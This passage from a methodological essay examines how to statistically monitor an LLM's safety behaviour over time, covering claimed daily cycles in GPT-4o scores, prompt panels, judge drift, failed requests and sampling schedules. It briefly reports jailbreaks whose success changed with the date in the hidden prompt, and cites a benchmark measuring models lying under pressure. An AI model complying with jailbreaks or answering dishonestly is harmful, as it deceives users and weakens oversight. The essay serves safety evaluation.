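while the observed variance was $0.0829^2 = 0.00687$. Sampling noise therefore accounts for about 98% of the variation between time slots, which leaves very little for cycles, trends or anything else. The estimate has some slack. A variance computed from about 700 readings is uncertain by around 5%, so the share that is not sampling noise could plausibly be as high as 13%. A value of 20% is difficult to reconcile with these figures. Tschisgale and Wulff themselves attribute the other 80% to sampling noise, but they got that number by subtraction, not by working out how much noise ten answers should produce.

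So where does the 20% come from? In a spectrum of pure noise with these settings, each frequency holds on average

$$1.5 \times \frac{2}{175} = 1.7\%$$

of the variance, where the factor 1.5 reflects the spreading caused by the Hann window. (Because of the spreading, the shares of all 88 frequencies add up to about 150%, so a sum of shares overstates what the peaks explain.) A noise peak has to be about 1.7 or 1.8 times the average to pass the threshold, and those that pass are about twice the average. Six of them would hold about 6 × 2 × 1.7%, or 20%, of the variance.

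The reported peaks match this closely. The table compares each one with the average power of noise, about 0.000118. The last column gives each peak's distance from the nearest frequency at which a weekly pattern can have power.

| Period | Reported power | Multiple of average noise | Distance from a weekly pattern's frequencies (cycles per day) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | 2.1 | 0.006 |
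| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | 1.8 | 0.040 |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | 1.9 | 0.063 |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | 2.3 | 0.000 |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | 1.8 | 0.069 |

All six peaks are only slightly above the height at which noise begins to pass. The tallest, at 21 hours, is the highest of 88 values, and between a third and a half of pure-noise series would contain a peak as tall. The range of 0.139 has the same weakness, because Tschisgale and Wulff calculated the heights of the six waves from these powers. Noise peaks selected in the same way would combine into a curve with a similar range.

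The scale of the reported powers is somewhat uncertain. The calculation assumes the "spectrum" scaling of SciPy, the software library that Tschisgale and Wulff used, in which a sine wave's power is half its amplitude squared. But an illustration and the list of peaks in their paper both set power equal to the amplitude squared. On that scale, average noise would be about 0.000236, and the six peaks would be no higher than ordinary noise, so they could not have passed the threshold. The first scale is therefore much more likely. The data and code are public, so this could be checked. The comparison of variances does not depend on the scale.

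### Whether the peaks fit a weekly pattern

A pattern that repeats exactly every week can have power only at whole multiples of one cycle per week, however irregular it is within the week. These frequencies are 0.143 cycles per day apart, so no peak can be more than 0.071 from the nearest one. Two of the six peaks are close to one of these frequencies, and the one at 5.5 days could come from the spreading of a weekly wave. The other three are almost as far from these frequencies as possible.

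Tschisgale and Wulff interpret the two fastest peaks as sidebands of 12-hour and 8-hour waves, which a daily rhythm would contain if it were not a pure sine wave. For the 9.6-hour peak, they cite sidebands at about 10.6 and 9.2 hours. However, two cycles per day plus or minus one per week gives periods of 11.2 and 12.9 hours, and neither is close to 9.6. The 8.6-hour peak is nearer to its proposed source at 8.4 hours, but a real 8.4-hour wave would again have produced more power at the frequencies in between.

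More generally, the explanation allows too much mismatch. Accepting 30.9 hours as a displaced 28-hour sideband means allowing an error of 0.080 cycles per day, and every frequency in the spectrum is within that distance of some multiple of the weekly frequency. The explanation would therefore have fitted any set of peaks, so the fact that it fits these is only weak evidence for it.

### What can be said for the finding

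Unlike earlier researchers, Tschisgale and Wulff sampled around the clock for three months, kept the snapshot and prompt fixed, and took several answers each time, which makes it possible to estimate the noise. They call the link to server load speculative and ask for tests with other tasks, other providers and locally hosted models.

The researchers' best evidence is that two peaks appeared where their theory predicted. The strength of that evidence depends on which list of periods they would have accepted before seeing the spectrum. If they had fixed only four periods in advance (7 days, 28 hours, 24 hours and 21 hours), chance would produce significant peaks at two or more of them only about 1.4% of the time, which would make the result respectable. However, their theory also predicts peaks at 12 and 8 hours, with sidebands around each. That brings the list to ten periods and raises the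 chance of two or more hits to about 9%.

The study could also have missed a small cycle. If GPT-4o's score had followed a steady 24-hour sine wave with an amplitude of 0.025, or five points from top to bottom, the wave would have passed the threshold about 95% of the time. A cycle of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. A two-point change matters a great deal when the harmful-compliance rate is only 2%, but results from one physics problem don't show how large a cycle in harmful compliance would be.

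The study therefore supports, but does not establish, the hypothesis that GPT-4o's performance had a daily or weekly cycle. The hypothesis has a plausible mechanism, but 20% and 14 points are not reliable estimates of how large such a cycle would be.

### Other repeated measurements

The largest day-by-day comparison found no effect. Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, asked five chatbots about medical emergencies in dental practice on seven consecutive days in March 2026. They collected 27,300 answers in English, Arabic and Chinese. Between 92.7% and 93.2% of the answers were correct each day, and the differences between days were consistent with chance (p = 0.96).

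Their test was less sensitive than it could have been because it treated each day's answers as a new random sample, although the questions were the same every day and the chatbots mostly repeated their answers. For three of the five chatbots the p-value was above 0.99, so the daily scores were much closer together than independent samples would normally be. Comparing answers to the same question across days would have revealed smaller changes. ChatGPT-5.2, for example, rose from 92.7% on the first day to 94.5% on the last, which was not statistically significant in their test (p = 0.54). Even if that rise was real, one week contains only one Sunday and one Saturday, so a weekday effect would look the same as a trend.

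*AI in respiratory care* describes a smaller test of the same kind. Six chatbots answered 60 yes-or-no questions a day for a week, along with some open-ended ones, and none showed a significant difference between days. With 60 answers a day, the test could have detected only a large change.

Researchers have collected longer series, but at a fixed hour. Lisboa, Braido and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of five free large language models in dental trauma*, put 60 true-or-false questions to five chatbots every day for 30 days, with and without an instruction to answer as a dentist. They collected all 18,000 answers between 4 and 5 p.m. so that server load would vary less. Accuracy varied enormously between questions but little between days. This is useful evidence against large day-to-day changes in accuracy, but measurements taken at the same hour every day can't reveal a daily cycle.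 The statistical model also estimated a single day effect for all five chatbots together, so if one provider's servers were overloaded on Mondays, the other four chatbots would dilute the effect.

Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026), in *GardenBench*, reached a different conclusion using a similar testing schedule. They ran just over 100 small tests, such as decoding ciphers and identifying birds, on 16 models at 2 a.m. Eastern time. They saw no steady rise or fall in scores over the last two weeks of August 2026, but they describe the daily fluctuations as meaningful because models changed places in the ranking. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on August 17 and behind it on August 23 and 26.

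Chance could easily explain this. The two models averaged 73% and 72%, and sampling noise on about 100 pass-or-fail tests can be as large as 4.5 points. The two models that fluctuated most, both from DeepSeek, could not process images and took only 35 of the tests, so their scores would vary more even if nothing had changed. To show that the models themselves varied, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues would need to run the tests several times each night and find less variation within nights than between them.

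Only one of these studies, *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots* (Kilimci, Başer Can and Tanalp, 2026), compared times of day. Kilimci and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o 25 yes-or-no questions about root canal treatment in the morning, afternoon and evening, from two accounts. ChatGPT-3.5 was right 81.4%, 88.9% and 82.2% of the time, and ChatGPT-4o 82.9%, 83.3% and 85.4%. The differences between times of day were not significant. However, each percentage is based on fewer than 50 usable answers and has a standard error of roughly five to six points, so the study could have missed a large cycle. Kilimci and colleagues also caution that local time is a poor guide to the load on a worldwide service.

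A test in *Agents of Discovery* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect of load because it recorded response times. GPT-4.1 worked on the same machine-learning task over five days, including a weekend. It responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API, but its average results stayed about the same. This is consistent with load affecting speed but not quality. However, the test was short, and the averages left out failed runs. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal. If high load caused runs to fail, the averages would not show it.

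Together, these results make it unlikely that the accuracy of popular chatbots swings by several points over a week. They are weaker evidence about pinned snapshots, since most of the researchers used chat websites, where a provider can change the model or add a search tool without notice. None of the researchers measured refusals, and a model might answer dental questions equally well at all hours but still refuse fewer dangerous requests when a safety filter is overloaded.

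### Day-to-day changes that are not cycles

A score can also vary between days by more than sampling noise without following a cycle. Some models receive the current date in a hidden prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of changing that date, and nothing else, for six open models run at temperature 0 on four standard tests. With the date fixed, every rerun gave identical text.

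Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of test items between correct and incorrect. Changing the batch size from 32 to 8 switched 4.2%, so the date mattered about as much as the best-documented effect of server load. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of items switched. As with batching, the switches mostly canceled out, so the accuracy score moved by a median of only 2.3 points.

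The date affected safety results too. Zahran and colleagues took jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that had worked on a small Llama model and replayed them with another plausible date. Between 15% and 32% of them stopped working. The overall rate of harmful compliance may not have fallen, though, because attacks that had failed under the original date weren't replayed, and some of them may have worked under the new one.

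Date effects move a day's eight readings up or down together. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled individual readings, which breaks up these groups and makes the shuffled series vary less from day to day than the real one. This sets the threshold too low for periods longer than a day, so random daily shifts can be mistaken for slow cycles. Shuffling whole days would avoid this when testing for a weekly cycle. The problem is probably small in the GPT-4o data, because little variation remains after accounting for sampling noise.

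### A test that could settle the question

As a first check, an analyst could use the first six weeks of the existing GPT-4o data to choose the periods and predict the best and worst hours, then see whether the prediction holds in the remaining weeks. If a cycle is real, its high and low points should fall at the same hours every week, which is unlikely if noise produced the pattern. The data may be too noisy to reveal a small cycle, but a 14-point swing should reappear clearly.

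A new study should name its periods before collecting data. The natural choices are 24 hours and 7 days, plus 21 and 28 hours if the aim is to test Tschisgale and Wulff's account. With four periods, a significance threshold of 1.25% for each keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%. To search the whole spectrum instead, researchers can record the highest peak in each shuffled series, measured against the normal noise at its frequency. A peak in the original series then has to exceed 95% of those maxima, which accounts for the number of frequencies searched.

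The study also needs more answers per slot. With 100 answers instead of ten, the sampling noise on this physics problem would fall from 0.082 to 0.026 per reading. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend covering at least one full week, with ten answers every hour, or 1,680 in total. A week is enough to give each hour and weekday equal weight in an average, but showing that a weekly pattern repeats takes several weeks. A longer run also makes it easier to separate a daily cycle from a one-off incident.

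A self-hosted control would help identify the source of any cycle. The researchers would run an open-weight model on their own server with no other users, send it the same prompts at the same times as the API model, and evaluate its answers with the same judge. If both models showed the same cycle, the cause would probably be something they share, such as the judge, the test program or a time inserted into the prompt. A cycle in only the API model would suggest that the provider's serving stack was the cause, though the two models might also respond differently to the same prompt. Testing one open-weight model on both a commercial host and a private server would remove that doubt, provided both used the same weights at the same precision.

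Researchers can also use the control to test whether their analysis can detect a cycle. They could add a small cycle on the private server, for example by sending 10% of requests to a weaker model every afternoon, without telling the analyst the schedule. If the analyst misses a two-point cycle there, failing to find one in the API model would not rule out a cycle of that size. Researchers could also track log-probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues did hourly on many endpoints, as a more sensitive measure alongside the safety score, as long as the analysis compares hours instead of averaging over whole days.

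## Choosing prompts, repeats and scoring

With ten answers per slot, the GPT-4o physics series was too noisy to reveal a cycle of one or two points, so a safety monitor needs more precise measurements. Much of the precision depends on choices an evaluator makes before deciding when to sample: which prompts to use, how often to repeat each one, and how to score the answers.

### How often a repeated prompt changes its label

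*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, measures this noise most directly. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random sampling, so a new seed can produce a different answer. A judge labeled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed.

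Part of that variation comes from changing the temperature. The table shows the share of prompts that received more than one label across five seeds at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

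This kind of flip rate grows with the number of tries, so it exaggerates how unreliable a score is. A prompt that gets an unusual label 2% of the time has a 33% chance of getting that label at least once in 20 tries.

Some flips come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text all five times for 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. At least nine of the model's 81 flips at that temperature were therefore scoring errors, like many of the apparent flips in Kadadekar's batching tests. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels for only one of the 643 prompts with identical text.

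Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures. These numbers come from checking how often the majority label of a few Llama answers matched that of the full set. A single answer matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The full set at each temperature had only five answers, so five answers always matched it, and the test can't show whether five are enough.

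The recommendation also has a different purpose from monitoring. A majority vote finds the most likely label for each prompt, but it distorts rates. If a model complies with a prompt 20% of the time, a majority of three answers will comply only 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five only 5.8%. An evaluator who wants a harmful-compliance rate should average the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

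### The noise of a fixed panel

An evaluator might send each of 240 harmful prompts once a day, in eight slots of 30 prompts. If 216 of the prompts never elicit compliance and the other 24 do so 20% of the time, the model complies with an average of 4.8 requests a day, a harmful-compliance rate of 2%.

The usual formula for the standard error treats the 240 answers as identical draws, each with a 2% chance of compliance:

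$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{240}} = 0.90 \text{ percentage points}.$$

But the answers are not identical draws. The 216 safe prompts add no randomness, and the evaluator asks exactly 24 risky ones every day. If prompt *i* elicits compliance with probability $p_i$, the standard error for the fixed panel is

$$\frac{1}{240}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} = \frac{\sqrt{24 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}}{240} = 0.82 \text{ percentage points}.$$

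The difference is the variance between prompts. For a single answer, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - p)^2 .$$

Here, 0.0196 = 0.0160 + 0.0036. The first term is randomness in the answers. The second term would matter if the evaluator drew new prompts each day, because some days would include more risky prompts than others. Repeating the same panel of prompts each day removes the second term.

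Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise, and points out that only prediction noise matters to someone interested in one specific set of questions. This applies to a monitor, since the evaluator wants to know whether the model has changed on the panel. Wang considers it wrong to ignore data noise in most evaluations, which use questions as a sample of some wider ability. A claim about the rate for harmful requests in general has to include both parts. In the example, even unlimited repeats would leave an uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.0036/240}$, or 0.39 points, about that rate.

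Using the simple binomial formula makes a monitor less sensitive because it sets the control limits too wide. These limits are the bounds beyond which the monitor treats a reading as unusual, often three standard errors either side of the average. In the example they are 11% too wide, but the error can be much larger. Suppose a model always refuses 160 of 200 prompts and refuses each of the other 40 only 30% of the time. Its refusal rate is 86%, and the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.45 points when the true figure is 1.45. A five-point drop would look like two standard errors when it is really almost three and a half.

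The evaluator has to estimate the $p_i$ from repeated answers. With *K* answers per prompt, the observed value of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is too small on average, and multiplying it by $K/(K-1)$ corrects this. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes another method, which rescales the limits by the observed variation. The analyst subtracts the average from each reading, divides by the reading's binomial standard error, takes the mean absolute difference between successive values, and divides that by 1.128 to get the scaling factor. If the readings vary exactly as the binomial formula predicts, the factor is about 1. Laney designed the method for data that vary more than this, but it also works for data that vary less. For the 240-prompt panel, the factor should be about 0.9.

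### Where to spend the repeats

Averaging *K* answers to each prompt divides the variance of the panel's score by *K*, so four repeats halve the standard error from 0.82 to 0.41 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that repeats can remove only part of the variance when the aim is to generalize to new questions. If question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, four repeats cut the variance by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. A fixed panel has no such limit, because reusing the same prompts removes the variance that comes from sampling them.

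Prompts don't all have to be repeated the same number of times. Asking all 240 prompts ten times would take 2,400 answers and reduce the standard error to 0.26 points. Asking only the 24 risky prompts ten times, and the rest once, would give the same standard error with 456 answers. The analyst must then average the answers to each prompt before averaging over prompts, or each risky prompt will count ten times as much as each of the others.

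Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Doing so changes the behavior being measured. In the simplest case, where one word decides whether the model complies, temperature 0 would turn a 20% chance of compliance into zero. The panel's harmful-compliance rate would fall from 2% to zero and stay there even if the underlying chance doubled to 40%. The evaluator should choose the temperature that the model's users encounter and keep it fixed, along with the system prompt and the maximum answer length.

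### Borderline prompts and broad panels

Prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers are the most sensitive to change. Suppose an update shifts the log-odds of compliance, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, by a small amount $\Delta$ on every prompt. The chance of compliance then moves by about $p(1-p)\Delta$, while the standard deviation of one answer is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

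$$\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)} ,$$

which is greatest at *p* = 50%. To detect the same shift, an evaluator would need about 13 times as many answers from prompts with a 2% chance of compliance.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, take this idea to its extreme by looking for "border inputs", for which two tokens tie as the model's most likely first token. Near temperature 0, a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie and the model starts to favor one token, whereas the first token stays the same for an input with a clear winner. To find border inputs, they send random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different tokens. The method detects changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods that use only the model's text. However, a changed token on a random input does not show whether the model has become less safe.

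A panel of borderline safety prompts is closer to what an evaluator cares about, but it is still unrepresentative. In Larsen's study, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 80% of the labels agreed, compared with 20% of misinformation requests and no self-harm requests. A panel selected for instability would contain many copyright requests and could miss a failure on self-harm. It would also exaggerate cycles, because rounding differences from batching affect near-ties most.

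Borderline prompts can also be scarce. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 7,063 harmless or controversial prompts and repeated each prompt four times to any model that refused it. Between 9 and 144 prompts per model then drew a mix of refusals and other answers. Prompts selected for mixed responses will also tend to show a less even mix when repeated, because some were selected by luck. The evaluator therefore needs to measure a new baseline after selecting the prompts.

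A broad panel covers more kinds of harm, and its stable prompts can reveal faults that barely change the overall compliance rate. The 240-prompt panel has 24 borderline prompts and 216 stable ones that have never produced a compliant answer. If a fault made the model comply with each stable prompt 1% of the time, the overall rate would rise by only 0.9 points, about one standard error, but there would be an 89% chance of at least one compliant answer from the stable group that day. The evaluator should therefore chart the two groups separately as well as together.

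The breadth of a prompt set depends on how varied the prompts are as well as how many there are. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Ten paraphrases of one request about explosives likewise cover little more than one request would. Their answers may be independent on an ordinary day, but an update would probably affect all ten.

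### Answers drawn in the same minutes

The standard errors above assume that answers are independent, but answers collected within a few minutes share the same server load, the same date in any hidden prompt, and perhaps the same failing filter. If one of these makes the model a little more compliant, it may do so for all 30 prompts in the slot.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they randomize whole clinics instead of individual patients, and they correct for it with the design effect. As *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains, the variance is larger than for independent observations by a factor of

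$$1 + (m-1)r ,$$

where *m* is the number of observations in a group and *r* is the correlation between two observations from the same group. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that even a low correlation can matter when groups are large. With *m* = 30 and *r* = 0.01, the factor is 1.29. The 240 answers then contain as much information as 186 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.82 to 0.93 points.

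This calculation assumes that a disturbance can affect any of the 30 answers in a slot, as a filter that timed out could. A disturbance that affected only the borderline prompts would multiply the variance by only about 1.02, because a slot contains on average three of the 24 borderline prompts. The larger factor from this calculation is the more cautious choice.

There seems to be no published value of *r* for safety scores, but the GPT-4o physics data give a rough idea of its size. The variance of Tschisgale and Wulff's ten-answer averages was 1.6% larger than independent answers would produce, which implies an *r* of about 0.002. Given the uncertainty in that variance, *r* could be between zero and about 0.017. An evaluator can estimate *r* the same way after a few weeks of monitoring. A real daily cycle would raise this estimate, because it also makes answers from the same slot resemble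 each other.

Because answers within a slot are correlated, they can never be equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent ones, or 100 if *r* is 0.01, however many the evaluator collects. With that *r*, doubling the daily total to 480 by asking 60 prompts in each of the eight slots gives the equivalent of 302 independent answers, while asking 30 in each of 16 slots gives 372. Extra answers are therefore better spread over more times of day.

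### A separate test for each metric

Refusal rates should be measured on two panels, one of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts that look alarming, such as a question about killing a computer process. If refusals rise on both panels, the model has become more cautious in general, whereas a rise on only the harmful prompts means it has become better at telling the two apart. Jordan found that current models answer nearly all the prompts in the older public sets of harmless prompts. These sets can still show that a model has become too cautious, but they leave little room to measure improvement.

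The evaluator also has to define a refusal, and published definitions conflict. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tells its judge not to count an answer to only part of the request as a refusal, and to count a garbled answer only if it clearly declines. Under the second rule, a server that returned garbled text at busy hours would lower the refusal rate without giving anyone dangerous information. Separate labels for refusal, partial compliance, full compliance and unusable text avoid this problem. The boundaries between labels can greatly affect the results. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

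Harmful compliance is rare, so false alarms from the judge can outnumber real cases. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked a judge's labels on 855 pairs of answers. The judge caught 95% to 100% of the unsafe answers, but only 50% to 69% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer and also flags 2% of safe ones. A true rate of 2% would then be measured as 3.96%, and if it doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise by only about half, to 5.92%. At the 2% true rate, the judge would flag nine or ten of the panel's 240 answers each day, few enough for a person to read them all and remove the false alarms.

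To test honesty, an evaluator must know either the right answer or what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) elicits a model's belief with neutral prompts, pressures the model to say something else, and compares the two statements. This separates lying from ignorance. The paper found that more capable models knew more facts but were not necessarily more honest. The benchmark has over 1,500 examples in six categories, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

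*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) still uses MASK and reports an honesty score of 53.6% for an unmodified Llama-3.3-70B. A rate near 50% is noisy, with a standard error of up to 3.2 points for 240 answers, so a panel large enough to measure harmful compliance may be too small to measure honesty. The score can also shift when the model's stated beliefs change, even if its answers under pressure stay the same, so a monitor should record both the beliefs and the answers. One MASK category avoids this problem by supplying the relevant facts in the prompt, so it needs no belief question.

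### Keeping the judge fixed

A change of judge can affect a safety score more than most changes to the model would. In Larsen's study, two judges labeled the same 35,005 answers and agreed on 89% of them, but one labeled 5.6% as fully compliant and the other 8.3%. Switching from the first judge to the second would therefore raise the measured rate of harmful compliance by about half. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges' verdicts changed when an answer was paraphrased or translated, so even a harmless change in a model's style could alter its safety score.

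The judge should therefore be a snapshot with fixed instructions and settings, though its verdicts can still vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Safety labels would probably flip less often, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which are the hardest to choose between.

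A judge reached through an API may have a daily cycle of its own. If the judge scores each answer immediately, its cycle will show up in the model's score. The evaluator can prevent this by storing the answers and scoring several days' worth together in random order. Stored answers also let the evaluator rescore the whole series when the provider retires the judge, and build the anchor set used later to check whether the judge has changed.

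### Empty and failed answers

Some requests return no usable answer, and these failures may be more common when load is high. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected incident reports up to August 2024 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays, with a peak between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. Staff write these reports, so the pattern may partly reflect when they are at work to notice or cause faults. Still, gaps in the monitoring data are likely to be more common during busy hours.

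Li and colleagues found that some hosts of open-weight models returned a success code for failed requests, along with an empty body or an error message. A program that checks only this code would pass the error message to the judge, which might label it a refusal.

Researchers treat missing results in different ways. Larsen excluded answers whose label the program could not read, which is harmless when they are less than 0.1% of the total. Jordan kept every trial and counted a missing verdict as not complying. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts a missing verdict as a safety failure. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of models that revise numerical estimates in groups, retried failed requests and then carried the previous estimate forward.

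How an evaluation handles failed requests can create or hide a cycle. Suppose that 12 of the day's 240 requests fail at random. Excluding them leaves the expected harmful-compliance rate at 2.0%, counting them as safe lowers it to 1.9%, and counting them as harmful raises it to 6.9%. If all 12 fall in two afternoon slots, counting them as harmful gives those slots a rate of 21.6%, and the chart shows a large daily cycle even though the model has not changed. Carrying old values forward can hide a real cycle, because it fills the busy hours with results from quiet ones.

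It is safest to report failures as a separate series and calculate the safety score from the usable answers. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026), which tests teams of models on coding tasks, counts timeouts, answers cut off by the length limit, and requests blocked by a safety classifier separately. Monitoring requires the same distinctions, since a classifier block is part of the served system's safety behavior and a timeout is not. The program should retry a failed request up to a fixed number of times, and only within the same slot, because a retry two hours later would measure the model under a different load.

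Even with these rules, the missing prompts may differ from the rest. If six of the 24 borderline prompts failed and all the others succeeded, the expected harmful-compliance rate would fall from 2% to 1.5%. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the analyst can compare each prompt with its own history and average the differences. The analyst can also check how much the missing answers could matter by calculating the rate with all of them counted as safe, then with all of them counted as harmful. With 12 missing answers, the two results differ by five percentage points, which is more than the harmful-compliance rate itself.

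## Choosing when and how often to sample

A badly chosen sampling interval can hide a daily cycle completely or make it look like slow drift, and later analysis cannot fully correct the error. A good schedule for the 240-prompt panel sends the prompts in eight slots a day, moves each prompt to a different slot every day, and runs for whole weeks. After 28 days, it can detect a daily cycle with an amplitude of about 0.75 percentage points.

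### How regular sampling hides or disguises a cycle

To follow a sine-shaped cycle with evenly spaced readings, an evaluator needs more than two readings per period. With fewer, the cycle appears at a slower frequency than its real one, or disappears. Engineers call this aliasing. If readings come at a frequency $f_s$, a cycle of frequency $f$ appears at

$$f_{\text{alias}} = |f - k f_s| ,$$

where *k* is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

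Suppose a model's harmful-compliance rate averages 2% and follows a daily wave, from 1% at 3 a.m. to 3% at 3 p.m. An evaluator who samples every 24 hours has $f = f_s$, so the apparent frequency is zero and every reading falls at the same point of the wave. Apart from sampling noise, the readings stay at 3% if taken at 3 p.m. and at 1% if taken at 3 a.m., and the evaluator can't tell from either set that the true average is 2%.

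Sampling every 23 hours makes a daily cycle look like a 23-day cycle. Each reading comes an hour earlier in the day than the one before. There are 24/23 readings per day, so the daily cycle appears at 24/23 − 1 = 1/23 of a cycle per day. If the first reading is at 3 a.m. and shows 1%, the reading 11.5 days later is at 3 p.m. and shows 3%. An evaluator who stopped there would conclude that harmful compliance had tripled, even though the model had behaved the same way every day. A program can cause the same problem by accident if it waits 24 hours after finishing each one-hour run, because it then samples every 25 hours and makes the daily cycle look like a 25-day cycle.

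Exactly two readings per period are not enough either. The dashboard *Did They Nerf Claude?* gives Claude models 50 science questions twice a day. If such runs took place at noon and midnight and the score peaked at 6 p.m., both would measure the midpoint of the daily cycle and miss the variation. The same schedule would capture the full swing if the score peaked at noon.

A real daily pattern is unlikely to be a pure sine wave, so it probably also contains shorter cycles. With eight readings a day, any cycle shorter than six hours will look like a longer one. A 4.8-hour cycle, for example, would look like an 8-hour one. Tschisgale and Wulff list this risk among the limitations of their three-hourly data.

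### Random times within fixed slots

Scheduled programs often start on the hour. If their requests briefly overload a server, an evaluator whose program also starts on the hour will measure the overload every time. Sampling at a random time within each slot turns this constant bias into noise, which averages out over many samples.

Dividing the day into eight three-hour slots and sampling at a random time in each is still better than choosing eight completely random times, which would leave any given slot without a reading on 34% of days. The slots give every part of the day the same number of answers while keeping the exact minute unpredictable. The evaluator can also give each of a slot's 30 prompts its own random time, so that a brief disturbance, such as a filter that fails for five minutes, is less likely to affect many of them at once.

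If the analyst treats every answer as if it came from the middle of its slot, the estimated amplitude of a 24-hour wave shrinks by only 2.5%. Using the recorded times avoids this loss.

The two-readings rule applies only to regular schedules, so an evaluator limited to one run a day can still measure a daily cycle by varying the hour. The order of the hours should be irregular. If the run moved three hours later each day, the daily cycle would appear in the results as an eight-day cycle. Running once in each of the eight three-hour slots, in a newly shuffled order every eight days, would instead spread the cycle's effect irregularly across days. The daily cycle then has to be stable for several weeks, because the analyst is comparing the morning of one day with the evening of another.

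### Rotating prompts through the slots

If the same 30 prompts always go out at 9 a.m., the evaluator can't tell whether an unusual score comes from the hour or from the prompts. A slot with six of the panel's 24 risky prompts, which elicit compliance 20% of the time, would have a harmful-compliance rate of 4%, and a slot with none would have a rate of zero. If the evaluator randomly assigns prompts to slots once and keeps that assignment, the slots' true rates have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. These differences can be mistaken for an effect of the hour, and they are larger than the cycle the evaluator hopes to detect. Collecting more data on the same schedule makes the false effect look more certain.

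Rotation removes it. Divide the panel into eight groups, numbered *g* = 0 to 7, and on day *d* send group *g* in slot

$$s = (g + d) \bmod 8 ,$$

meaning the remainder after dividing by 8. Each group moves one slot later every day and meets all eight slots in 8 days. The week contains 8 × 7 = 56 combinations of slot and weekday, and each group meets every one of them exactly once in 56 days. This works because 8 and 7 have no common factor. With seven slots a day, a group would return to the same slot every Monday, and the rotation would never separate the prompts from the weekly pattern.

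Once early data show which prompts are risky, the evaluator can put three of them in each group. This balances the slots every day as well as over the full rotation. Grouping them this way also helps when the monitoring period is not a multiple of eight days. Over 28 days, for example, each group runs four times in half the slots and three times in the other half.

When prompts rotate one slot later each day, the daily cycle cancels out of the panel's daily average but appears as an eight-day wave in charts of single prompts.

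### Whole weeks and long records

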